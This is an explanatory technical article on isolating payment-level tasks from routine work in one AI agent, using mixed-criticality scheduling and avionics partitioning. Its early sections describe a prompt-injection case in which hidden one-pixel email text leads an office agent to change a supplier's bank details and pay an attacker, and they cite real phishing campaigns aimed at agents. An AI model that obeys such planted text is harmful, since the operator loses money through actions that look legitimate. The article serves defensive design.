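# Isolating high-stakes and low-stakes tasks within a single AI agent deployment

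## The problem of mixing high-stakes and routine work in one agent

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, edit a database, or send money. Operators often give one agent a mix of these tools, and a wrong call does far more damage with some than with others. Someone can delete a clumsy draft reply in a minute but may never recover money sent to a stranger's bank account. Isolating high-stakes from low-stakes tasks means building the agent so that an error or attack in the routine part of its work cannot spread to the dangerous part, even though both run in the same deployment.

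Aircraft and car designers face a similar problem when they run software of unequal importance on one computer, and they use the theory of mixed-criticality scheduling to address it. Very few people have tried to apply that theory to agents.

### The agent loop

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "tools in a loop to achieve a goal" after crowdsourcing 211 rival definitions. Besides the model, the loop needs a scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and applies rules. (Many engineers say "harness".) Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, took readers through the version that OpenAI uses in its coding agent, Codex. Stripped of detail, it goes like this:

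1. The scaffold builds the context, meaning all the text that the model receives at a step: the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. If the model requested a call, the scaffold runs the tool. The model itself runs nothing; it only produces text.
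4. The scaffold adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write much the same loop as an algorithm over a growing list of messages. In simplified notation, let $M_0$ hold the instructions and the request. At step $k$ the model produces $x_k = \mathrm{LLM}(M_k)$, the scaffold runs the tool call in $x_k$ to get a result $r_k$, and the next context is $M_{k+1} = M_k + x_k + r_k$. The thirtieth tool call therefore depends on the results of the previous twenty-nine, whichever tasks they served.

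Very little is removed from an agent's context as it works. In Codex, Bolin explains, each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows past a threshold, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation. This compaction doesn't protect against planted text, since a summary can preserve a planted sentence as easily as a true one.

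An agent's tasks become coupled because they share everything by default, whereas conventional mail and payment programs share data only if a programmer arranges it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source assistants (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. None had a deliberate policy for isolating one task from another, although the developers of one had made security a main aim.

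### An office agent and two ways to lose money

An agent in a small company's accounts office might read the shared inbox and draft replies for a clerk to check and send. It might also pay suppliers and edit the list of approved payees, which holds the bank account numbers the payment tool can send money to. Drafting is a routine action, a tool call that does little harm if misused and is easy to undo. Paying suppliers and editing the list are privileged actions, tool calls that could do serious or irreversible harm if misused. Most of what arrives in the inbox is untrusted content, text that someone other than the user or operator could have written.

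The clerk asks the agent to answer the overnight mail and pay whatever is due. One message appears to be from a customer asking about delivery times. Below the question, the sender has added in white one-pixel type that the stationery supplier has changed banks and that the payee list must show the new account number before the next payment. The agent drafts an answer about delivery times. The attack has had no effect so far, and a clerk who checked the draft would find nothing wrong with it.

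Twenty tool calls later, the agent opens a genuine invoice from the stationery supplier. The planted sentence is still in the context, a few thousand words earlier, when the model chooses a privileged action. The model proposes a call that changes the supplier's account number, then a call that pays the invoice. The agent has permission for both, so the scaffold runs them and the attacker receives the full amount of the invoice.

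The attack is a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. It resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking the data as data, makes an attack harder but doesn't create that distinction.

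Attackers are already trying this on inboxes. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Emails to financial controllers carried invoices for about $88,000, a fabricated reply chain and a discount that was about to expire. They also contained text meant for an AI system, which was white, one pixel high and encoded in Unicode characters that most programs do not display. Two weeks earlier, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) had reported a similar find by the security firm Barracuda. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another firm, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These reports document attempts, which are weaker evidence than payments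 that agents actually made.

An attacker can also compromise the agent through one of its tools, without writing to the inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government agencies, describes a scenario similar to the office agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action in them.

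The office agent can also lose money without an attacker. Suppose a printing firm first quoted the office £14,800 and later came down to £11,200, and the agent drafted the replies to both offers. The invoice then arrives as a poor scan with an illegible total. The payment tool requires an amount, so the model supplies £14,800, which appears beside the firm's name in its context. A filter for hostile instructions would have found none, and a rule against reading strangers' mail would not have helped because the printer is a known supplier. Only a check on the payment itself could have caught the error.

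Mistakes of this general kind are common enough to appear in a small test. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran three agents through 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer support and office productivity, to test for data leaks with no attacker present. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Because the study tested for data leaks rather than mistaken payments, it doesn't give an error rate for the office agent, but it is evidence against assuming that an agent is safe when nobody is attacking it.

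### Why operators keep one agent

Using two unconnected agents, one with access to the mailbox and one with access to the bank, is difficult because the paying agent needs the supplier, amount and invoice number from an invoice in the inbox. If a clerk retypes these details, the company loses much of the labour it bought the agent to save. If software transfers them, the agents are connected again, and an attacker's account number does just as much harm when it arrives in a form field. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for separate functions, but it also asks for strict controls on the handoffs between them.

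The shared context is also useful. If an agent drafted a complaint yesterday about a broken delivery, its context contains a good reason to hold back the payment. A separate payment agent given only an invoice number and an amount would not have that reason. The complaint can affect the payment because the agent handles both tasks in one context, which is also how the planted sentence affected it.

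Saving computation is another reason to keep both kinds of work in one agent. Suppose each tool call adds 1,000 tokens to the context. Over 40 calls, a server that processes the whole prompt each time handles 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens. With prompt caching, the server reuses its earlier work and processes only 40,000 new tokens. Bolin notes that this works only if the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, with an identical set of tools. A second agent with its own instructions and tools can't use the first one's cache, so it has to process in full anything both must read. Changing an agent's tools partway through a conversation also loses the saving, so any defence that temporarily removes tools requires extra processing.

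Running several agents also brings its own problems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists specialisation and parallel work as advantages of multi-agent designs, but also lists two disadvantages: the new communication channel between the agents and the difficulty of tracing a fault to any one of them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would avoid the problem, but people already give agents riskier work. Pirch and colleagues report that people entrust OpenClaw-style assistants with stock trades and smart-home devices, and that the OpenClaw project had passed 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. Scientific laboratories also mix high-stakes and routine work. *APEXA* (2026) describes a system for a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, in which one agent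 holds all 61 tools, from data processing to commands that move physical motors. Ordinary server code checks every motor command before it reaches the hardware, so the designers do not rely on the model to issue only safe commands.

### Partitioning against sharing

The standard advice in computer security is least privilege, the rule that each component should have only the permissions its job requires. This works well when the job is narrow. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to the live system. But the office agent's job is broad and requires the payment tool. If an operator applies least privilege once, to the agent as a whole, the agent will always have access to both the mailbox and the payment tool, even though it doesn't need the payment tool while answering a question about delivery times.

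David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would have stopped the stationery fraud. Taken literally, it would also stop the agent from paying any invoice it had just read, because the supplier who wrote the invoice has no authority to pay itself.

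Real-time engineers face the same conflict. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, Burns and Davis (2022) say the basic question of their field is how to reconcile "partitioning for (safety) assurance and sharing for efficient resource usage". They point out that without partitions, engineers would have to build every component to the standard of the most critical one, at a potentially massive cost. In the accounts office, that would mean checking every draft reply as carefully as a payment. An informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, similarly suggests finding the most critical AI tasks and confining them to a small amount of computation, much as firms let only a few trusted employees access the bank account.

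Burns and Davis also distinguish multiple-criticality systems, which aim for complete isolation, from mixed-criticality systems, which trade some isolation for shared resources. Two unconnected agents would be a multiple-criticality system, and the office agent would be a mixed-criticality one. This comparison goes beyond their review, which concerns processors rather than language models. It is also imperfect, because in the scheduling problems they survey, one task mostly harms another by taking processor time it needs, whereas a harmful email can change what the agent does in another task.

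Hardly any published work applies mixed-criticality theory to isolating tasks inside an agent. The paper with the closest title, Zakerian's *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), is about self-driving vehicles that send computing jobs to nearby servers. Some jobs are urgent, such as obstacle detection, and others are not, such as infotainment. A conventional scheduling rule finished 90.2% of the urgent jobs on time. Adding language-model agents to adjust the rule's settings gave no improvement under steady load and a statistically significant but tiny gain of 0.005 during a sudden surge of urgent jobs. These agents help schedule other programs' work, and Zakerian does not examine how one of an agent's own tasks might affect another.

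Other related papers each cover half of the subject. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) applies mixed-criticality theory in full, but to accelerator chips. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) surveys isolation in agents and sorts the literature by the boundary at which isolation first fails, but does not rank tasks by the assurance they need. The closest work in practice may be the drone control interface in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), which assigns each of its 98 tools to a tier, from read-only to always-critical, and requires a second, confirming call before a critical command takes effect. Those tiers rank commands, but they do not separate the text that a model read for a harmless command from the text on which it bases a dangerous one.

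## Criticality levels, time budgets and modes in real-time systems

Aircraft and car engineers rank software by the harm it could do, and they need more evidence that a program won't fail if it is more dangerous. For a program with deadlines, part of that evidence is a proof that it always finishes in time, even when less important programs share its processor. Mixed-criticality scheduling is the theory behind such proofs. The survey of the field by Burns and Davis covers 660 related papers, according to a paper in the workshop volume *WMC 2022 Proceedings* (2022).

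### Tasks, deadlines and criticality levels

A real-time system runs the same tasks over and over, for example reading a sensor 20 times a second. Each run of a task is a job. In the usual model, four values describe a task $i$:

- the period $T_i$, the shortest time between the arrival of one job and the next;
- the deadline $D_i$, the time after its arrival by which a job must finish;
- the worst-case execution time $C_i$, the most processor time that a job can need;
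- the criticality level $L_i$.

Many systems give each task a fixed priority, and the processor always runs the waiting job with the highest priority, interrupting a lower-priority job if necessary. A task's priority can differ from its criticality, which reflects the harm its failure could cause. A cabin display that refreshes every 10 milliseconds needs a high priority or it will always be late, although a late frame harms nobody. The display may therefore have to run ahead of a navigation task that has a deadline of one second but whose failure could kill people. Much of the theory deals with the consequences of running less critical tasks first.

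Burns and Davis define criticality as "the level of assurance against failure needed for a system component". *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers assign a level. They list the ways each function could fail (a wrong result, a late result or none), trace the effects on the whole system and grade the severity. They then consider safeguards, such as a backup component, that would limit the damage. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. ISO 26262, the car standard, also considers how likely the dangerous situation is and whether the driver could stay in control. If the driver could easily stay in control, the level often drops by two steps. The level so assigned depends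 on where engineers use the code and what surrounds it, as well as on the code itself.

### Two time budgets for the same code

Engineers rarely know a program's true worst-case execution time, because it depends on factors such as the path taken through the code and the state of the processor's caches, so they estimate it. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) started the field with the conjecture that these estimates get larger as engineers need more confidence in them. For unimportant code, engineers might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests. For more important code, they might write tests meant to provoke the worst case, and for the most important, they might analyse the possible paths and count instruction cycles. The same code then has several values of $C$, one for each level of assurance.

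Vestal proposed that the proof for each task should use execution times estimated to the level of assurance that task needs. A proof about a level A task must use the pessimistic times for every task that can delay it, while a proof about a level D task can use the ordinary measurements.

He tried this on workloads from three avionics systems and calculated the largest factor by which all the execution times could grow with every deadline still guaranteed. For one workload, the new analysis raised the factor from 1.08 to 1.20. For the other two, he also cut long critical tasks into short slices so that they could have higher priorities, and the factor rose from 1.24 to 1.76 and from 1.07 to 1.70, which leaves room for much more software on the same hardware. But the engineers had not collected their data for this purpose, so he had to guess the figures for each level, and he calls the results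 suggestive rather than conclusive.

His data also give the conjecture little support. In the one workload he prints in full, the engineers' allocated budgets exceed the longest measured times by 15% to 19% for level A tasks, 53% for the only level C task, and 0% to 48% for level D tasks. These margins show no visible trend across levels, but they don't refute the conjecture, because they come from different tasks and the conjecture is about the same code under different methods.

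Graydon and Bate examined the conjecture method by method in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*. A measurement never exceeds the true worst case and a sound analysis of the code never falls below it, so the analysed figure is at least as large as the measured one. The difference is sometimes within 20% and sometimes, on chips with several levels of cache, 100% or more. They found no clear order between other pairs of methods. The conjecture therefore holds where engineers measure the ordinary software and analyse the critical software, which is probably the case that matters most.

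Some engineers instead fit a curve to the measured times and use it to choose a budget with a failure rate they can accept. In an illustration by Burns and Davis, any given run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding a budget of 55 time units and a 1 in a billion chance of exceeding a budget of 70. Such a curve can't account for a code path that the tests never reached.

A badly tested program could also enter an infinite loop, which would make any estimate of its execution time meaningless. In Vestal's solution, the operating system stops the program when its time budget runs out, so the limit holds even if the program is faulty. This is called time partitioning, and aircraft computers apply the same principle to memory and devices. The code that stops programs needs the highest level of assurance in the system, because every proof relies on it.

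### Switching from LO mode to HI mode

The simplest way to protect critical tasks is to give them all priority over the others. An overrun in an unimportant task then can't delay a critical one, even without monitoring. But this can waste almost the whole processor. In an example from Burns and Davis, an unimportant job needs 1 unit of time and is due in 2, and a critical job needs $G$ units and is due in $G+1$. If the unimportant job runs first, both finish on time. If the critical job runs first, both finish on time only if the processor is at least $(G+1)/2$ times as fast, which is 50 times for $G = 99$.

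This cost is one reason why designers build mixed-criticality systems and accept less than complete isolation. The best-known compromise for fixed priorities is adaptive mixed criticality, from Baruah, Burns and Davis, in *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*. It has two levels, HI and LO. A LO task has one time budget, $C(\mathrm{LO})$. A HI task has two: $C(\mathrm{LO})$, which the designer expects to be enough, and a larger $C(\mathrm{HI})$, which satisfies the authority that certifies the system. The rules are:

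1. The system starts in LO mode, in which all tasks run in order of priority.
2. A monitor tracks how much processor time each job has used.
3. If a job uses up its $C(\mathrm{LO})$ without finishing, the system switches to HI mode.
4. In HI mode the scheduler runs HI tasks only and abandons the LO tasks.
5. A further rule can return the system to LO mode, for example when no HI job is waiting.

A criticality mode is a system-wide state that determines which tasks are guaranteed to meet their deadlines, and under what assumptions. In LO mode, every task has this guarantee if every job stays within $C(\mathrm{LO})$, so the designer gets a system that works fully under realistic assumptions. In HI mode, only the HI tasks have a guarantee, which holds if they stay within $C(\mathrm{HI})$. This assures the certifier that critical tasks will work even under pessimistic assumptions.

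To prove such guarantees, engineers calculate a response time $R_i$ for each task, which is the longest possible time between a job's arrival and its completion, and compare it with the deadline. Bate, Burns and Davis (2022), in *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*, give the formula for LO mode as

$$R_i(\mathrm{LO}) = C_i(\mathrm{LO}) + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i(\mathrm{LO})}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(\mathrm{LO})$$

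Here $hp(i)$ is the set of tasks with higher priority than task $i$. The brackets mean rounding up, so each bracketed term is the number of jobs of task $j$ that can arrive while the job of task $i$ is unfinished. Because $R_i(\mathrm{LO})$ is on both sides, engineers solve the equation iteratively. They start with $R_i = C_i$, compute the right-hand side, substitute the result back in, and repeat until it stops changing or passes the deadline.

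For a HI task, the response time that allows for a switch is

$$R_i(\mathrm{HI}) = C_i(\mathrm{HI}) + \sum_{j \in hpH(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i(\mathrm{HI})}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(\mathrm{HI}) + \sum_{k \in hpL(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i(\mathrm{LO})}{T_k} \right\rceil C_k(\mathrm{LO})$$

where $hpH(i)$ and $hpL(i)$ are the higher-priority tasks of HI and LO criticality. The higher-priority HI tasks can interrupt task $i$ throughout its response time, and the formula assumes that they use their large budgets. The LO tasks can interrupt it only up to $R_i(\mathrm{LO})$. If the job is still unfinished at that point, some job must have overrun, so the system has already switched modes and dropped the LO tasks.

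### An example with two tasks

Suppose two tasks share a processor, with times in milliseconds:

| Task | Level | Period and deadline | $C(\mathrm{LO})$ | $C(\mathrm{HI})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LO | 10 | 3 | none |
| B | HI | 30 | 8 | 23 |

If A has the higher priority and both tasks start at time 0, the iteration for B in LO mode goes from 8 to 11 to 14 and stays there, so $R_B(\mathrm{LO}) = 14$. Two jobs of A can arrive in that time, so $R_B(\mathrm{HI}) = 23 + 2 \times 3 = 29$. This is within B's deadline of 30, so the system passes.

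Stepping through time gives the same result. A runs from 0 to 3, B from 3 to 10, and A's second job from 10 to 13. B resumes at 13, and at 14 it has used its 8 milliseconds. If B hasn't finished by then, the system switches to HI mode and drops A. B may need another 15 milliseconds, which takes it to 29.

If A kept running, its third job would occupy the processor from time 20 to time 23. By time 30, B would have run for only 21 of the 23 milliseconds it needs, so it would miss its deadline.

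Giving B the higher priority doesn't help. Even when B behaved normally, A would wait 8 milliseconds for it and finish at 11, one millisecond late. No priority order could guarantee both tasks under the pessimistic budget, because they would need $23 + 3 \times 3 = 32$ milliseconds in every 30. Under the expected budgets they need only 17. The system can drop A in an emergency, so A can use the processor the rest of the time.

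An engineer can try both priority orders for two tasks, but twenty tasks have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. Vestal used an older algorithm by Neil Audsley, which assigns priorities from lowest to highest. It finds any task that would meet its deadline at the lowest priority, assigns it that priority, and repeats with the remaining tasks. In the example, B would meet its deadline at the lowest priority and A would not, so B gets the lowest priority. Baruah and colleagues proved that within each criticality level the task with the longest deadline is always the best candidate, so $n$ tasks need at most $2n - 1$ checks, or 39 for twenty tasks.

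### How much the switch gains

Burns and Davis reproduce a comparison of four ways to protect HI tasks, which Baruah and colleagues ran on random task sets. Each set had 20 tasks, about half of them HI, and each HI budget was twice the LO budget. Baruah's team generated 1,000 sets at each of many processor loads, from 2.5% to 97.5%, and counted how many sets each scheme could guarantee. The table lists the schemes from least to most effective.

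| Scheme | What happens at run time |
|---|---|
| Criticality first | Every HI task has priority over every LO task. Nothing monitors execution times. |
| Vestal's original scheme | LO tasks can have higher priorities than HI tasks. Nothing monitors execution times, so engineers must also verify LO tasks to the HI standard. |
| Static mixed criticality | A monitor stops each job at the budget for its own level. If a HI task overruns its LO budget, LO tasks keep running but may be late. |
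| Adaptive mixed criticality | If a HI task overruns its LO budget, the system drops the LO tasks. |

Monitoring brought a large improvement over Vestal's original scheme, and dropping the LO tasks brought another. With its more precise test, adaptive mixed criticality came close to the upper bound for any fixed-priority scheme. The ranking of the schemes stayed the same when the number of tasks, the share of HI tasks and the ratio between the budgets changed. A proof also establishes part of this ranking by showing that the adaptive scheme can guarantee every task set that the static scheme can.

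The comparison has two important limits. It counts the systems that engineers could prove safe in advance and doesn't measure how much LO work gets done when jobs actually overrun. It also assumes that monitoring and switching between tasks add no overhead. Burns and Davis cite work by Sigrist and colleagues, who found overheads of up to 97% in two common kinds of implementation.

### Safe in both modes and late during the change

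In the two-task example, a job of B takes at most 14 milliseconds in LO mode. If the system is already in HI mode when the job arrives, A isn't running and the job takes at most 23 milliseconds. But a job under way when the mode changes can take 29 milliseconds, because it has to wait for A, as in LO mode, and then needs the long execution time of HI mode. If B's deadline were 25 milliseconds, an engineer who checked the two modes separately would approve the system even though B could finish 4 milliseconds late.

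Baruah and colleagues show that finding the worst moment for a mode switch is hard. In their example, a task takes at most 50 units in LO mode and 40 in HI mode, but 52 if a certain job of another task arrives 4 units late. The delay postpones the switch, so a LO task runs two more times before the system drops it. An exact test would have to try every pattern of arrivals like this, so engineers use upper bounds that are safe but too high. For this task, the simple formula above gives 90 (the original paper printed 85, which Burns and Davis corrected), and a more detailed method gives 59.

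The hazard of changing modes is older than mixed-criticality theory. Burns points out in *System Mode Changes* that cars and aircraft have always had modes, such as cruise control or the "limp home" mode that follows an engine sensor failure. In his example, a task goes from needing 6 ticks of processor time every 20 ticks to needing 3 every 10. It uses 30% of the processor before and after, yet the change can make other tasks miss their deadlines. An agent that loses or regains tools partway through its work also changes mode, although the real-time papers don't make that comparison.

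Burns describes three ways to manage a mode change. An immediate change stops the old jobs at once. A bounded change waits until none of them are left. A phased change lets old jobs finish while new ones start, and is the hardest to analyse because the load during the overlap is typically higher than in either mode alone. Designers often forbid a second change until the first is complete, but they cannot control when a task overruns its budget. A car might enter collision-avoidance mode just as a critical task overruns, so engineers have to check that combination too.

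### What happens to the less critical work

Practising engineers object that LO tasks also matter. A level B task is less critical than a level A task, but its failure could still kill some of the people on board. Graydon and Bate write that it "strains credulity" to suppose that some tasks need never run again after a brief overload.

One reply is that the system should never enter HI mode. Even the LO budgets are usually pessimistic, so an overrun counts as a fault, and Burns classes the switch as graceful degradation after a fault. On this view, the theory only requires a proof that HI tasks would survive if LO tasks stopped, and designers can keep as much LO work running as the proof allows. Burns and Davis accept that this argument is less convincing for cars, where switches may happen in practice.

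Researchers have therefore found many ways to degrade LO tasks without abandoning them. Some of these would work in the two-task example, because at time 14 B needs up to 15 more milliseconds and has 16 left, which leaves at least 1 to spare.

- **Smaller budgets.** Cut A's budget from 3 milliseconds to 1, perhaps by running a simpler version of the task. A's job at time 20 then delays B by 1 millisecond, and B finishes at exactly 30.
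- **Longer periods.** Double A's period to 20. After the job at time 10, the next arrives at 30, and B finishes at 29 as before. Later jobs of B also finish within 29 milliseconds, even if the system stays in HI mode.
- **Dropping only some tasks.** This needs more than one LO task. Burns and Davis describe a scheme by Fleming and Burns in which designers rank applications by importance, and the system abandons the least important first.

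The system can also let jobs finish once they have started, move LO tasks to another processor, or run them only when the processor would otherwise be idle. *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (Guo et al., 2018) applies graceful degradation to a single processor. All these methods depend on spare time, so they protect LO work only as far as the HI guarantee leaves time for it.

It is often better to avoid the switch. Bate and colleagues raise the budgets that trigger it as far as the equations allow. In the example, B's trigger can rise from 8 to 14 milliseconds. This increases $R_B(\mathrm{LO})$ to 20, but still only two jobs of A can arrive in that time, so $R_B(\mathrm{HI})$ remains 29. B can now overrun its expected time by 6 milliseconds without affecting A.

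### Returning to LO mode

The simplest rule for returning to normal mode is to wait for an idle instant, when the processor has finished every job that arrived earlier. No work from the emergency is then left to delay later jobs. But a busy processor may take a long time to become idle, and LO tasks stay switched off until it does.

Burns and Davis describe a faster alternative, the bailout protocol, which tracks the extra processor time that overrunning tasks use. The system recovers this time when other tasks finish early or do not run, and it can return to normal soon after recovering all of it.

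Bate and colleagues noticed that the formula for $R_i(\mathrm{HI})$ already includes interruptions by LO tasks up to $R_i(\mathrm{LO})$, so dropping those tasks earlier adds no guarantee. Their revised protocol measures elapsed time instead of processor time. It switches modes only when a HI task is still unfinished at $R_i(\mathrm{LO})$, and it switches back as soon as no unfinished HI job has passed its $R_i(\mathrm{LO})$.

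Suppose in the example A's jobs take only 1 millisecond each and B needs 10. B starts at time 1 and has used its 8-millisecond budget by time 9. The original protocol leaves LO mode then and drops the job of A that arrives at 10. The revised protocol would not switch until 14, so A's job runs from 10 to 11, B finishes at 12, and the system stays in LO mode.

A simulation compared both protocols on 500 task sets in which each HI job had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overrun. Under the revised protocol, the number of LO jobs dropped or finished late fell to 2.5% of its original value, and the time in degraded mode fell to 1.7%. No HI task missed a deadline under either protocol. An exact test would pass some systems under the original protocol that it would fail under the revised one, but this makes little difference in practice because engineers use the simpler test.

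Graydon and Bate also want designers to say what happens when a HI task overruns even its HI budget. In Bate and colleagues' model, the operating system aborts the job, which protects the other tasks but not the function the job was performing.

### Disputes over the meaning of criticality

Researchers have never agreed on what "criticality" means. Graydon and Bate found that papers used the word for at least three things: the integrity level that a safety standard assigns, the importance of finishing on time, and engineers' confidence in a time estimate. These can vary independently. A late result from a function with a high integrity level might be harmless, even if a wrong result would be dangerous. When a combat drone enters a dogfight, vision becomes more important and de-icing less important, but engineers' confidence in the execution times stays the same. Graydon and Bate would use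 a separate word for each idea. Burns and Davis report Burns's suggestion that "multi-model systems" would be a better name for the field, because it studies systems with several sets of assumptions about the same tasks.

The distinction is useful for the accounts-office agent, although these papers do not apply it to agents. A payment needs strong assurance against error but can usually wait an hour. A reply to an angry customer may be urgent but need little assurance. An operator who ranked the two tasks on a single scale of importance could easily protect the wrong one.

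Esper and colleagues blame some of the confusion on the price of the safety standards. Many researchers couldn't afford them, so they relied on earlier papers and repeated those papers' mistakes. Ernst and Di Natale (2016), in *Mixed Criticality Systems - A History of Misconceptions?*, observe that industry and much of the research community seem to pursue different objectives. Other researchers say they also reject graceful degradation for industrial systems because it could lead to disasters. If that is right, more elaborate ways of degrading LO tasks won't satisfy industry, because a certifier may not accept planned failures in any task that matters.

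Graydon and Bate propose a more modest role for the theory, in which it supports partitioning instead of competing with it. Safety standards typically let developers build the less critical software to a lower level only if they can show that the parts don't interfere with each other. Mixed-criticality scheduling could help to show that they don't interfere with each other's timing.

### What engineers use

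Bate and colleagues say that avionics companies have begun to adopt adaptive mixed criticality, and that the industry prefers the simple test in the equations above to more precise ones. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of ten schedulers in four hypervisors, programs that let several operating systems share one computer. None of these schedulers, however, has a criticality setting or can change criticality mode, so designers have to express criticality indirectly, through partitions, time budgets, caps or priorities.

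Only two of these schedulers, both in the Xen hypervisor, check that the total processor time promised does not exceed what is available. One uses a fixed timetable, and developers added the check to the other in September 2026, after the latest release. Mignerey and colleagues had to leave out closed products such as PikeOS and QNX, and an operating system running on a hypervisor could still manage its own modes. Even so, the survey suggests that, nearly twenty years after Vestal's paper, these tools provide fixed budgets and partitions but designers have to build modes themselves.

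Recent research still uses the two-mode model. In *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines*, each task on the accelerator chip has an expected execution time for LO mode and a worst-case time for HI mode. *Improving Mixed-Criticality Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the fixed rules with a scheduler that learns from experience, and in simulations it learned to favour HI jobs when the system degraded. The scheduler completes as many HI jobs as it can, but there is no proof that they will all finish, so a certifier could get only a statistical estimate of a particular task's response time.

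### Data that crosses levels

The standard model assumes that tasks are independent and share only the processor. Real tasks also exchange data, and a time budget doesn't protect a task from a wrong value that arrives on time. Burns and Davis report strong objections to letting data flow from low-criticality to high-criticality software unless the critical software can cope with unreliable input. Graydon and Bate heard in confidence of critical functions that do depend on less critical ones. The developers justified this by designing the critical function to tolerate bad or missing input.

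A LO task can also delay a HI task by locking a shared resource, such as memory, that the HI task needs. Burns and Davis describe a solution by Brandenburg, who puts every shared resource behind a small server that tasks can reach only through a fixed protocol. Tasks of any criticality level can then use the resource, and only the servers and the software behind the protocol need the highest assurance.

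In the office agent, the main danger is data, and a time budget would not stop the planted sentence about the supplier's bank account. The equations also require a numerical upper limit on how much one task can take from another, and nobody has one for how much an email can influence a payment. The closest match in real-time engineering is partition enforcement, which restricts what one program can read, write and send to another.

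## How partitions are enforced in aircraft computers and separation kernels

A partition is a share of a computer's memory, time and devices that other components cannot disturb except through permitted channels. Older airliners did not need partitions because each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, had its own computer. A fault in one function could reach another only along the few wires between them. This design required as many as 50 processors for the major functions of a large airliner, according to *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999).

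In newer designs, several functions share a computer, which saves weight and power but creates new ways for faults to spread. Rushby cites the Phobos 1 spacecraft, which was lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

### What partitions save

Burns and Davis noted that all the software on an unpartitioned computer must meet the strictest level present, since a bug in the least important program could overwrite the most important one. Suppose a computer runs 10,000 lines of level A control code and 90,000 lines of level D maintenance code. Without partitions, all 100,000 lines must meet level A. If a kernel of 10,000 lines enforces partitions, only the 20,000 lines of kernel and control code must meet level A.

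The cost of certification can also make an aircraft less safe because, as Rushby points out, it discourages engineers from adding useful but inessential software, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot, to a critical function. Partitions also make later changes cheaper because engineers can add a new partition without repeating every test on the existing ones, as VanderLeest and Thompson (2020) explain in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics*.

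Rushby recommends partitions even between programs that all meet level A, because showing that a program performs its own function is much easier than showing that it never has unintended effects on other programs.

### Rushby's standard for partitioning

Rushby's "Gold Standard" for partitioning compares the shared computer with an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and every message between partitions has its own wire. The shared computer should contain faults as well as that system would. Partitions only have to remove the extra danger that comes from sharing, so the shared computer doesn't have to survive a broken processor, since a function with its own computer would be just as vulnerable to that.

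Rushby credits three engineers at Collins, an avionics company, with a second version of the standard, which requires that software in other partitions have no effect on how a program behaves or performs. This version is more useful to developers because they can test their program on the real computer with the other partitions empty and expect the same behaviour when those partitions are full. But it only works for programs that never communicate. A program that sends data to another is supposed to affect it, so the standard needs a way to tell intended effects from unintended ones.

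### Protecting memory and devices

Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, or from commanding its devices. The usual enforcer is the memory management unit, a part of the processor that checks memory addresses. It works together with the kernel, the small core of the operating system:

1. Before a partition runs, the kernel loads a table of the memory addresses that the partition may use.
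2. The kernel starts the program in the processor's restricted "user" mode, in which the program can't change the table.
3. The hardware checks every read and write against the table. If the program tries to reach any other address, the hardware blocks it and returns control to the kernel.
4. When the partition's turn ends, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers and loads those of the next partition, along with its table.

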